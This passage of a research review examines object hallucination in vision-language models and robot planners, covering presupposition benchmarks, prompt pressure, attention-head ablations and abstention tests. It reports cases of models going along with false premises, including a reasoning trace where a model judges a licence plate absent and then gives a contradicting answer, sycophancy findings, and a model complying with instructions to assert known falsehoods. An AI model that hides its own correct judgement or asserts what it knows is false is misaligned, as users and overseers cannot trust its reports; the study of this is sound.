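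The share of ordinary captions with at least one hallucinated object also fell, from 53% to 15% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 38% to 19% for Qwen2-VL. Shorter captions may account for some of this drop, because a third of the description pairs came from a method that, used alone, shortened Qwen2-VL's captions by more than 70%.

### Objects that resemble something in the picture

HalluScope's absent objects fit the scene, but they need not look like anything in it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, chose absent objects that do. In one of their photographs, a person on a bench holds a newspaper, and the question is about a magazine. A VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, went through 258 MSCOCO photographs and proposed for each one a visible object and an absent one that someone might mistake it for at a glance. The researchers then asked ten models four questions about every photograph. They also ran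 five of the models with step-by-step reasoning, and the averages below include those five extra runs. The examples use the newspaper:

| What the question does | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether a visible object is there | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Asks whether a look-alike is there | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Presupposes an absent object chosen without regard to resemblance | Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | 72.8% |
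| Presupposes a look-alike | Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | 43.5% |

In the last two rows, a model is right only if it says the object is absent or declines to choose for that reason. Accuracy on presupposed look-alikes ranged from 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B.

Resemblance and presupposition seem to reinforce each other in most models. If they caused errors independently, a model's accuracy with both should be roughly the product of its accuracies with each alone. Without step-by-step reasoning, that product averages 56% across the ten models, well above their actual average of 45.2%. For the two best models, Qwen3.5-Plus and Seed-2.0-Lite, the product nearly equals the measured accuracy, so there is no sign of reinforcement.

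The averages look sound. A human check found that 113 of 114 objects labelled absent were really absent, and using a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, changed the ten models' average on presupposed look-alikes, without reasoning, only from 45.2% to 42.4%. The ranking is less secure, because Qwen3.5-Plus selected the look-alikes partly by judging whether they were absent, which is the same judgement the questions test. Wang and colleagues checked for favouritism by changing the judge, but they kept the same objects.

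They compare the effect with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 finding that questions presupposing an object made witnesses more likely to report later that they had seen it, even when it had not been there. The comparison is loose because Loftus's witnesses answered from memory, while a VLM has the picture in its input when it answers.

### Does reasoning help?

Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. When a question falsely presupposed a look-alike object, all five did worse with reasoning, and their average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus fell the most, from 74.8% to 36.8%. Increasing the reasoning effort did not steadily improve accuracy in the two Seed models, the only ones where the researchers could adjust it.

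Reasoning did not make the models worse at recognising objects. When the question was simply whether the look-alike was in the image, the same five averaged 79.3% without reasoning and 81.2% with it. More than two thirds of the errors on presupposed look-alikes involved an object that the same model had correctly rejected when asked directly. (For the two Qwen3-VL models, the version with reasoning is a separately trained model, so part of the difference there may come from training.)

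In one printed example, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether the license plate was to the left or right of the street sign, in a photograph with no license plate. In its reasoning, the model searches for something that resembles a plate, concludes that there isn't one, and even considers that the user may be mistaken. It continues, "But I have to answer the question," and looks for things the user might have taken for a plate. The "For Rent" sign would make the answer "right", and the "Chapman Court" sign would make it "left". The model's final answer is that the license plate is to the right of the street sign.

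The model had found the correct answer and then given a different one, which an agent that received only the final sentence could not detect. In the newspaper example, by contrast, the model described "a newspaper or a large magazine" and dropped the doubt while working out where the object was in the picture. The researchers had a language model sort the errors on objects that the models had rejected when asked directly. The most common error was treating the visible object as evidence for the absent one.

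Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, tried to separate models that miss a faulty premise from models that notice it but go along with it. They offered only wrong options, and when a model picked one, they repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake. They then asked again with an instruction not to be sycophantic. They call it "authority bias" if the model denies the mistake both times, and "sycophancy" if it admits the mistake the second time, whether or not it did the first time. Larger models showed less authority bias and, in most cases, more sycophancy. The faulty premises concerned colours and positions, not absent objects. The questions also had no "none of these" option, so a model that picked an option and also pointed out the mistake may have been following the format.

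Other studies found that reasoning helps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, gave models a mix of questions that an image could not answer and misleading questions that it could. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when necessary made it refuse too often, and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning gave a better balance between answering and refusing. In tests without images, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured factual accuracy as the wording presupposed a claim more strongly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 61.6% without reasoning, but only from 68.2% to 67.3% with it. GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate with reasoning at every level, though strong presuppositions reduced its accuracy about as much as they did without reasoning.

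The difference may arise because thinking longer about a factual claim can bring up knowledge that contradicts it. When a model is asked whether a magazine is in the "upper half" or "lower half" of a picture of a newspaper, longer reasoning gives it more chances to find something that could pass for a magazine. If so, reasoning should do less damage when the prompt lets the model say that the object is missing, as a request for a description does. None of these studies tested that directly.

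### Pressure to give an answer

The phrase "I have to answer the question" suggests that demanding an answer has an effect of its own. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) varied the force of that demand in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They generated 800 images in which the requested information was missing. Most showed unreadable name badges or clocks without a valid time, and 200 showed scenes missing an expected object, such as a speaker with no microphone. They paired each image with five increasingly forceful prompts. For a badge, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the strongest demands the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

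In a test of nine fairly small open-weight models, stronger prompts usually produced more unsupported answers. From the mildest prompt to the strongest, the share of unsupported answers rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. But InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14% and 15% throughout, and Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level, then fell to 0.1% at the strongest. The figures are rough, because the paper gives DeepSeek-VL's average over the five levels as 61.8% in its text and 52.2% in its table.

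The evidence is weaker for absent objects. Several models almost never reported one, however strong the prompt. In one printed example, a model's answer at the two mildest prompt levels is that there is no microphone. At the next two levels it reports one on the podium, and at the strongest level it again reports that there is none.

The prompts also differ in their instructions, not only their tone. The strongest one for objects tells the model to answer "PRESENT" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent, so a model that gives this answer may be following the rule rather than hallucinating. In addition, 22 of the 100 images in which a person's behaviour implies the object failed the researchers' automated check, so some of the reported objects may have been in the picture.

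The answer format may also push a model to report an absent object. Zhu and colleagues scored models on questions with false visual premises by averaging how often they refused and how well they explained the refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86 out of 100 on open questions and 22 on multiple-choice ones. None of the 18 models scored above 37 on multiple choice. The questions may not be equally hard in the two formats, but a list of options, like "left or right", leaves a model little room to reject the premise. The goal-conditioned prompt in *PRISM* falls between the two formats. It asks for key elements, which invites the model to name some, but the answer is free-form, so the model can still say that no egg is visible.

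### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

The results on stronger models conflict. In the open questions from Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35, while the much smaller Gemma-4-26B scored 86.5. Those figures are hard to trust. A model that accepts every premise should do well when the question has an answer, but on answerable open questions with a misleading premise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.8, below the 28.0 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. That suggests a problem with how the responses were collected or graded. OpenAI's o1, which had the best overall score of the closed models, also helped write and filter the questions.

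In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme false premise, that there is an image at all. They asked questions about pictures they had not supplied. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions common in benchmark tests, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. So a presupposition could still mislead these models, at least when no picture contradicted it.

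In tests without images, models show signs of progress at rejecting false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports rejection rates of 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, complies more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts to assert claims it knows to be false. None of the image tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

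## What happens inside the model when the prompt overrides the image?

A model whose answer matches a false prompt may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and followed the prompt anyway. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates the second case by using only images that the model has already read correctly. The prompts misstate the number of objects, such as by asking for a description of four waterlilies when the picture shows three. The researchers nearly eliminated the error by disabling three to ten small components of each model. Prompts that mention absent objects seem to be a harder case.

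### Four waterlilies where there are three

The researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first asked each model to count the objects of a certain kind in a photograph, and kept the photographs where its count was correct. They then asked the model to describe one to five more of those objects than the photograph showed.

When the picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they adopted the false number in the prompt in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With five or more objects, the false number appeared in up to 80–90% of answers, and the size of the error made little difference. In one case, a model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision adopted such extreme numbers less often than the other two models.

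The models also invented details to fit the number. Given a picture of two pairs of leggings, Qwen2-VL described a third pair that was white and had no pattern. The standard definition of object hallucination excludes counting errors, but an agent relying on this description could reach for a pair that doesn't exist.

### How sure the model is of what it sees

The researchers attribute the change at about five objects to a drop in the models' confidence. When asked only for the count, the models gave the true number a high probability for small groups. For larger groups, the true number was still the top answer, but more of the probability went to neighbouring numbers.

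The correlation between these probabilities and conformity to the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Squaring these values shows that confidence could account for about 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation. The paper doesn't make clear whether it used the probability of the true number or the false one, and a positive correlation fits the explanation only if it used the false one.

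Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, provide better evidence because they varied the difficulty themselves. In one test, the picture shows a red square and the accompanying text implies that it is blue. They made the picture harder to interpret by shrinking or partly covering the square, and the text harder by replacing "blue" with a clue, such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

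They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. With $H_t$ for the model's entropy when it has only the text and $H_v$ when it has only the image, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If $H_t$ is 0.5 and $H_v$ is 1.5, the result is −1, so the model is more certain of the text than of the image. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this value rose, but the models switched from text to image at different values. The Qwen models tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

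The prompt should therefore influence the description more when an egg is half hidden behind a bowl than when it is in plain view. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment didn't involve goals.

### Disabling attention heads

The language model inside a VLM processes the image and the prompt as one sequence of tokens, through a series of layers that each contain several attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. A head can thus carry information about the "4" in a prompt to where the model is about to write a number.

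To find the heads responsible, the researchers disabled them one at a time by mean ablation. If $H_t$ is now a head's output at token $t$, and the sequence has $T$ tokens, mean ablation replaces every output with the average:

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

The outputs are vectors, but if they were single numbers, outputs of 2, 8 and 5 would all become 5, their average. The head still adds a signal of ordinary size, but it's the same everywhere, so it can't deliver a particular detail to a particular place.

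Disabling the most influential head corrected 49% of the errors in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. The researchers then disabled the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two. As a control, they disabled equally many random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind:

| Model | Answer | All heads working | Random heads disabled | Selected heads disabled |
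|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | False number | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 |
| | True number | 45.7 | 48.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | False number | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 |
| | True number | 37.7 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | False number | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 |
| | True number | 30.5 | 34.0 | 70.9 |

The control makes it unlikely that disabling an arbitrary small set of heads would have the same effect. But some answers changed from the false number to neither number. In Qwen2-VL, the share of answers with the false number fell by 53 percentage points, while the share with the true number rose by only 33. The share with neither rose from 6% to 26%.

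Disabling the top ten heads instead of the top three cut Qwen2-VL's correction rate from 67% to 3%, probably because the extra heads are needed to generate ordinary text.

These experiments are easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, showed that a natural way to program the ablation disables a mixture of heads instead of the intended one. In GPT-2 small, a text-only model, none of the five heads that this method ranked highest were among the five that a correct method found. Huang also recommends choosing heads on one set of examples and testing them on another. The counting study doesn't describe such a split, but it does test the same heads on a different task.

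### Colours and side effects

In that task, the prompt named a false colour, for example by asking the model to describe a purple banana when the one in the picture was yellow. Disabling the heads chosen for counting reduced the share of answers with the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. With the heads disabled, 10–16% of each model's answers mentioned no colour. So the heads affect colours as well as numbers, and seem to help copy details from the prompt more generally.

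The side effects were small. When the models were asked to count objects, accuracy changed by about a point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. The models could still repeat a sentence when told to, and their scores on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, changed by less than two points.

The researchers also used POPE to check general ability, and disabling the heads raised accuracy by at most one point. POPE includes questions about absent objects, so it also tests object hallucination directly. If the same heads caused models to say "yes" to absent objects, disabling them should have raised accuracy more, although the overall score might not show a gain on absent objects if it was offset by a loss on present ones. These heads matter when a prompt states a false detail, but apparently much less when a question only names an object.

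### Does the copying come from the language model?

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model, Qwen2, with different vision encoders and different ways of connecting the two. The same two attention heads ranked first and second in both, and five of the top ten were the same. Ten heads picked at random from the several hundred in each model would usually have none in common. The researchers conclude that the copying arises mainly in the language model.

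The overlap is good evidence of where the copying takes place, but weaker evidence of how it arose. Developers train the language model further when they connect it to a vision encoder, and the heads may have taken on this role then. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that heads that retrieve information from the image also occupy similar positions in VLMs built on the same language model, so a shared position doesn't show that a head deals only with language. In Janus-Pro, which uses a different language model, the most influential head attends almost entirely to the image.

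*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support for inheritance. It scored heads by how truthful they are to the supplied context, and found that VLMs largely keep the scores of the language models they came from. The counting study doesn't include a more direct test, which would disable the same heads in Qwen2 itself, with a written description in place of the picture.

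Work on agents also points to the language model rather than the vision encoder. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. Its accuracy on questions about images from those environments rose by up to 11 points, while the relevant information in the vision encoder's output stayed about the same. Before training, a text token received about eight times as much attention as an image token, and training reduced the ratio only slightly. Raising the original model's attention to the image, without any reinforcement learning, reproduced part of the gain, so attention seems to be one cause among several.

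### When the object is absent

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, tested absent objects directly. They paired questions that presuppose an absent object with neutral questions about the same image. For each head, they inserted its output from the neutral question into the model's processing of the false one. They then measured the change in the model's preference for the false answer:

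$$\log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

In five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some attention heads pushed towards the false answer and others pushed against it. The push against it depended more on a few heads, with the top five supplying 27% of it, while the top five heads pushing towards the false answer supplied 14% of that push.

Disabling the 30 to 64 heads that contributed most to the false answer reduced errors in every model, while disabling random heads changed little. Most of the errors remained, though, with reductions ranging from 5 points in Qwen3-VL (31% to 26%) to 26 points in InternVL3 (69% to 43%). In the counting study, far fewer heads accounted for nearly all of the false numbers, and many of these heads were in the first layer. The heads that Jiang and colleagues found were mostly in the middle and later layers. Accepting an absent object may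 therefore involve a different process from copying a number, although the two studies used different models and methods.

The model may also contain a signal that the object is missing and still answer as if it were there. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, asked LLaVA-1.5 open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", and 88.6% of its answers were correct. When a yes-or-no question named something absent, such as a bed when the dog was in a meadow, only 48% of its answers were correct. A small group of the model's neurons responded differently to words for absent things, but doubling their activity raised accuracy on these yes-or-no questions only to 50.5%. Training a detector on these neurons and letting it overrule the model raised accuracy to 77.5%, though the detector also overruled some correct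 "yes" answers.

Vision-language models don't always favour text over the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked about one or the other. LLaVA-OneVision often reported what was in the picture even when the question was about the caption, yet the same model adopted the false colour in 99% of its answers in the counting researchers' colour test. One possible reason is that the false colour was part of the instruction, as a goal is, while the caption was only material to report on.

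### Copying a detail and inventing an object

Copying might explain why the VLM in *PRISM* reported a CD, because the goal named one. It can't explain why a model whose goal is to heat an egg would report a microwave, because the prompt never mentions one. The model has to supply the microwave from its co-occurrence prior or its knowledge of cooking. Even the CD case is only loosely similar to the request to describe four waterlilies, because that request made a claim about the picture and the goal didn't.

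Ordinary captions are a closer comparison for objects that the prompt never mentions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) identified 32 heads across 19 layers of LLaVA-1.5 that were linked to absent objects in captions. They retrained only those heads, making object words less likely whenever the heads' attention to the image was low. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 37% to 23%, while retraining random heads from the same layers brought no improvement. However, the captions became half as long and mentioned 70% of the real objects, down from 78%, so part of the improvement came from captions that covered less of the image.

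The heads involved also depend on the form of the answer. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ranked LLaVA-1.5's heads by their contribution to hallucination. Rankings from two sets of yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.82, but rankings from yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the same images correlated at only 0.12.

Another test blocked the answer's tokens from attending directly to the image. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell only from 80.9% to 79.7%, because the question's tokens could still take in information from the image. In captions, though, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. A goal-conditioned description is a kind of caption, so the heads that matter for short questions may not be the ones that lead a model to report an absent CD. None of these studies compared the heads a model uses to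 describe a scene with and without a goal.

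## Do robot planners invent the objects their tasks require?

Robot planners often invent objects, even when they have a correct written list of what is in the scene. Chakraborty and colleagues gave language models household tasks that didn't match the available objects. In the hardest condition, more than a third of the objects in GPT-4o's output were not in the scene. Most of these tests involve no images, so they measure planning errors rather than perception errors.

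Each model received a task in ordinary language and a list of the objects in a simulated home and their possible states. It had to turn the task into symbolic goals, which specify what should be true when the robot finishes, such as the light being on or the soap being inside the washing machine. In a full system, other programs would turn these goals into movements, so a goal that included a nonexistent washing machine would cause problems at every later stage.

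### Tasks that do not fit the scene

The tasks came from an existing benchmark that uses two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The researchers made 2,574 prompts by changing either the task or the list of objects, and tested 12 models.

| Change | Example | What counts as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Add a distractor to the task | A laundry task also mentions a refrigerator, which the scene lacks | A goal that involves the refrigerator |
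| Remove a needed object from the scene | The task is to put books into a carton, but the list has no books | A goal that involves books |
| Rename objects in the scene | The task mentions a bucket, which the list calls a pail | Using "bucket" instead of "pail" |
| Replace the whole scene | The task is to put soap into the washing machine, but the list has only a table and a plate | A goal that involves the soap or the washing machine |

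Adding a distractor or using a synonym doesn't change which goals are correct. When needed objects are missing, Chakraborty and colleagues count only a refusal or an empty set of goals as correct.

These are the results for VirtualHome, as the percentage of mentioned objects that were not in the scene (the per-object form of CHAIR):

| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Mismatched scene |
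|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

GPT-4o ignored nearly all the distractors, but in mismatched scenes it did almost as badly as the much smaller Llama-3-8B. A model can easily drop a distractor and plan the rest of the task, but in a mismatched scene there is nothing left to plan, so it has to decline. Hallucination rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the task descriptions are closer to the goals, but GPT-4o still reached 31.9% in mismatched scenes there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash hallucinated no objects in that condition.

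Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at ignoring distractors and keeping to the names in the list, but worse when the task needed an object that was absent. The share of absent objects rose from 18.4% to 36.0% in mismatched scenes and from 0% to 12.6% in BEHAVIOR. This resembles the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found when models reasoned about questions that presupposed a look-alike object.

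The printed reasoning of smaller models suggests how this can happen. In one example, a version of Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 writes that the washing machine isn't on the list but should be included anyway, since "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

### When a mention is not an invention

Some outputs that count as hallucinations would do no harm. In one example, the instruction is to place books on a shelf and "Be sure not to bump into the printer," but there is no printer. The model includes a goal that the robot not be touching the printer. This counts as a hallucination, although a robot would always meet that goal. A goal of putting absent books into a carton also counts as a hallucination, but it could send a robot searching for them.

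The synonym test has a similar problem, because a model that writes "bucket" for a pail has not invented an object. The wrong name may still break a program that looks up objects by name, but a table of synonyms would fix that.

Even when the scene contains no book, a goal that the book should be on the shelf is a faithful translation of "Place book on the shelf", because the goal describes what the user wants rather than what is there now. The model's mistake is failing to object to the task. That is serious for a robot, but it differs from reporting a book that isn't in the scene. The scores also don't distinguish a model that overlooks the book's absence from one that notices it and translates the task anyway.

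The scores can also miss bad plans that include no absent objects. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another responded that there was no cat to pick up and substituted picking up some clothes. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore counted how many of the outputs without hallucinated objects were refusals or empty plans. In VirtualHome's mismatched scenes, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17% for Mistral Large.

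When only some of the needed objects were missing, none of the five models compared refused in more than about 20% of outputs. But refusing may not always be best. A robot with no soap could reasonably load the washing machine and report that the soap is missing.

### Adding a picture

In a small experiment with three VLMs, the researchers supplied VirtualHome's images of the scene instead of the list, or along with it. They used only the distractor prompts, because the other changes would have required altering the simulated rooms. The table gives the percentage of distractors that appeared in the output, which is the measure that they call POPE:

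| Model | Image only | List only | Image and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-11B-Vision | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

Replacing the image with a correct list helped by only 2 to 5 points. Models given the list still accepted about a third of the distractors, so poor vision explains little of the error in this test.

Having both sources helped more. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the model checking one against the other, but the experiment doesn't rule out that seeing the same information twice also helped. All three models are small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones, which mostly ignored distractors in the text-only tests.

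### Correcting the plan afterwards

The researchers also tried giving a model feedback on its first answer and asking it to revise. General feedback told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene. Specific feedback named the absent objects, in the form "The scene does not contain" followed by a list. These are the percentages of absent objects that appeared in the output, again in VirtualHome:

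| Model | Prompt | No feedback | General feedback | Absent objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Distractor | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| | Mismatched scene | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Distractor | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| | Mismatched scene | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen-14B | Distractor | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| | Mismatched scene | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Telling the model which objects were absent removed nearly all the distractors. In mismatched scenes, however, between a quarter and two fifths of the absent objects remained, so this feedback doesn't ensure that a model will give up the task.

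The specific feedback depends on knowing which objects are false. Here, a program can easily find them by comparing the goals with the list. An agent with only a camera has no such list, and if it gets the information from a VLM, the feedback will contain the VLM's mistakes.

### Newer models and real camera images

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested several newer VLMs in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, though not the strongest available at the end of 2026. They paired 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. For each image, one instruction named an absent object, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there was no duck. The VLM received the image and the instruction and had to respond as the robot. A language model then judged whether the VLM had proposed a plan or had abstained,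 for example by refusing or asking for clarification.

| Model | Abstained when the object was absent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

The newer models did not do consistently better. GPT-5.4 abstained least, and Google's specialised robotics model did much worse than its older general one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have scored better because it also proposed the absent objects used in the test. The low abstention rates are surprising because the absent objects were supposed to be implausible in the scene, and models usually rule out a rubber duck on a workbench more easily than a microwave in a kitchen.

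But a model that doesn't abstain hasn't necessarily invented an object. Yeke and colleagues had a language model sort GPT-5.4's 5,289 failures, which cover all eight types of faulty instruction in the benchmark. In 430 of them, GPT-5.4 made up a target, such as a red card beside a box. In another 90, it substituted a similar object, such as a toy apple for a real one. But in 287, it planned to search for the object and then act, which is sensible for a robot that can move around. In the largest group, with 964 failures, it chose arbitrarily between objects that were present.

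More reasoning again worsened performance. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7% of the absent-object instructions with no reasoning, but on only 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

The prompt had a far larger effect. The standard prompt asked the model what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention refusing. Adding a policy that allowed abstention and listed reasons for it raised GPT-5.4 Mini's overall rate on 1,000 instructions from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's from 18.2% to 90.8%. The models may often have been able to recognise the problem but, without permission to refuse, proposed a plan anyway.

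However, every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The results don't measure how often the new prompt would make a robot refuse a valid request. Zhu and colleagues found that an instruction to refuse when necessary made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse too often.

Software agents have a related weakness. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models detected explicit contradictions far more reliably than missing information. A searchable record of the building may help a robot by letting its planner look up whether an object is there. The planner in *OntoPlan* (2026) asked for clarification when it couldn't find a skateboard in the living rooms it had been told to search. But it misread another impossible instruction as a request about lamps and planned to turn one on.

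### Searching a room before reporting that an object is missing

A single image can't prove that a room has no plate. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have to go to a room, search it, and report whether the object is there. It cites a study in which people misremembered where an item was about once in seven tries, so a robot should expect some requests for objects that aren't where the user says they are.

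The researchers started from 3,314 instructions for moving through 3D scans of real buildings. A language model rewrote each one to name a plausible object that wasn't in the room. An object detector then searched every view of the room, and if it found the new object, the researchers tried another. Each original instruction and its rewritten version form a pair with the same starting point and target room, so an agent can't do well by always giving the same answer. The researchers checked 5% of the pairs by hand and found errors in fewer than 2%.

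The main score, REV-SPL, rewards a thorough but efficient search. For one episode it is equivalent to

$$S^r \, S^d \, C \, \frac{\min(p, \ell)}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

where $S^r$ is 1 if the agent reached the room, $S^d$ is 1 if its final answer was right, $C$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view, $p$ is the length of its search path and $\ell$ is the length of a reference path. An agent that answers correctly after seeing 80% of the objects gets 0.4 if its path is twice the reference length, and also 0.4 if it is half. The formula stops agents from scoring well by giving up at the door. As printed, though, it also gives almost nothing to an agent that spots the object from the door and correctly stops there.

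The researchers' own method, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to reach the room. A language model then directs the search, using captions, an object detector and estimates of how much open space lies in each direction. The results below are for buildings that did not appear in training. The third column is the second divided by the first, which shows how often an agent was right once it had reached the room.

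| Method | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, a trained navigation model | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT, a language model using captions | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT, a language model using a map | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 1.5% |
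| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the best agents did little better than chance at deciding whether the object was there. ROAM's advantage over DUET comes mostly from reaching the room more often and searching it better. These figures combine false reports of absent objects with failures to find real ones, so they don't give a hallucination rate. In a separate analysis of feasible instructions, Su and colleagues found that 56% of ROAM's mistaken "not found" answers came from failing to reach the room, and 31% from uncertain perception.

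Longer searches also make false detections more likely. ROAM reports the object as found as soon as the detector's confidence passes a threshold in any view. If a detector had a 3% chance of a false alarm in each view, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten views would be $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. A goal-conditioned description has the same weakness, because the VLM can wrongly report the missing egg at any step.

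### Teaching robots to reject impossible instructions

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into robot movements, usually without writing a description or plan that anyone could check for absent objects. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained one to respond in words when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. If told to close a blue safe when there is only a jar, it should reply that there is no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. If told to do something absurd, such as open "the top elephant", it should report that it can't find an elephant and stop.

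On nine simulated tasks, the trained model detected every plausible false instruction. It also detected every absurd one in seven of the tasks and 80% of them in the other two, an average of 95.6%, although the paper's text gives 97.8%. LLARVA, the base model, detected none, but its developers had never trained it to reject anything. The training didn't seem to reduce performance on ordinary instructions, where the trained model succeeded 43% of the time and LLARVA 39%.

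A model's overall score can hide its failure at the task itself. The trained model never closed a jar, but it scored 50% overall on that task because it rejected all the false instructions.

The test may also be too easy. Phrases like "open the middle block" and "open the top elephant" are odd in any scene, so a model could learn to reject them from the wording alone. A harder test would use the same ordinary instruction in two scenes, one with the object and one without.

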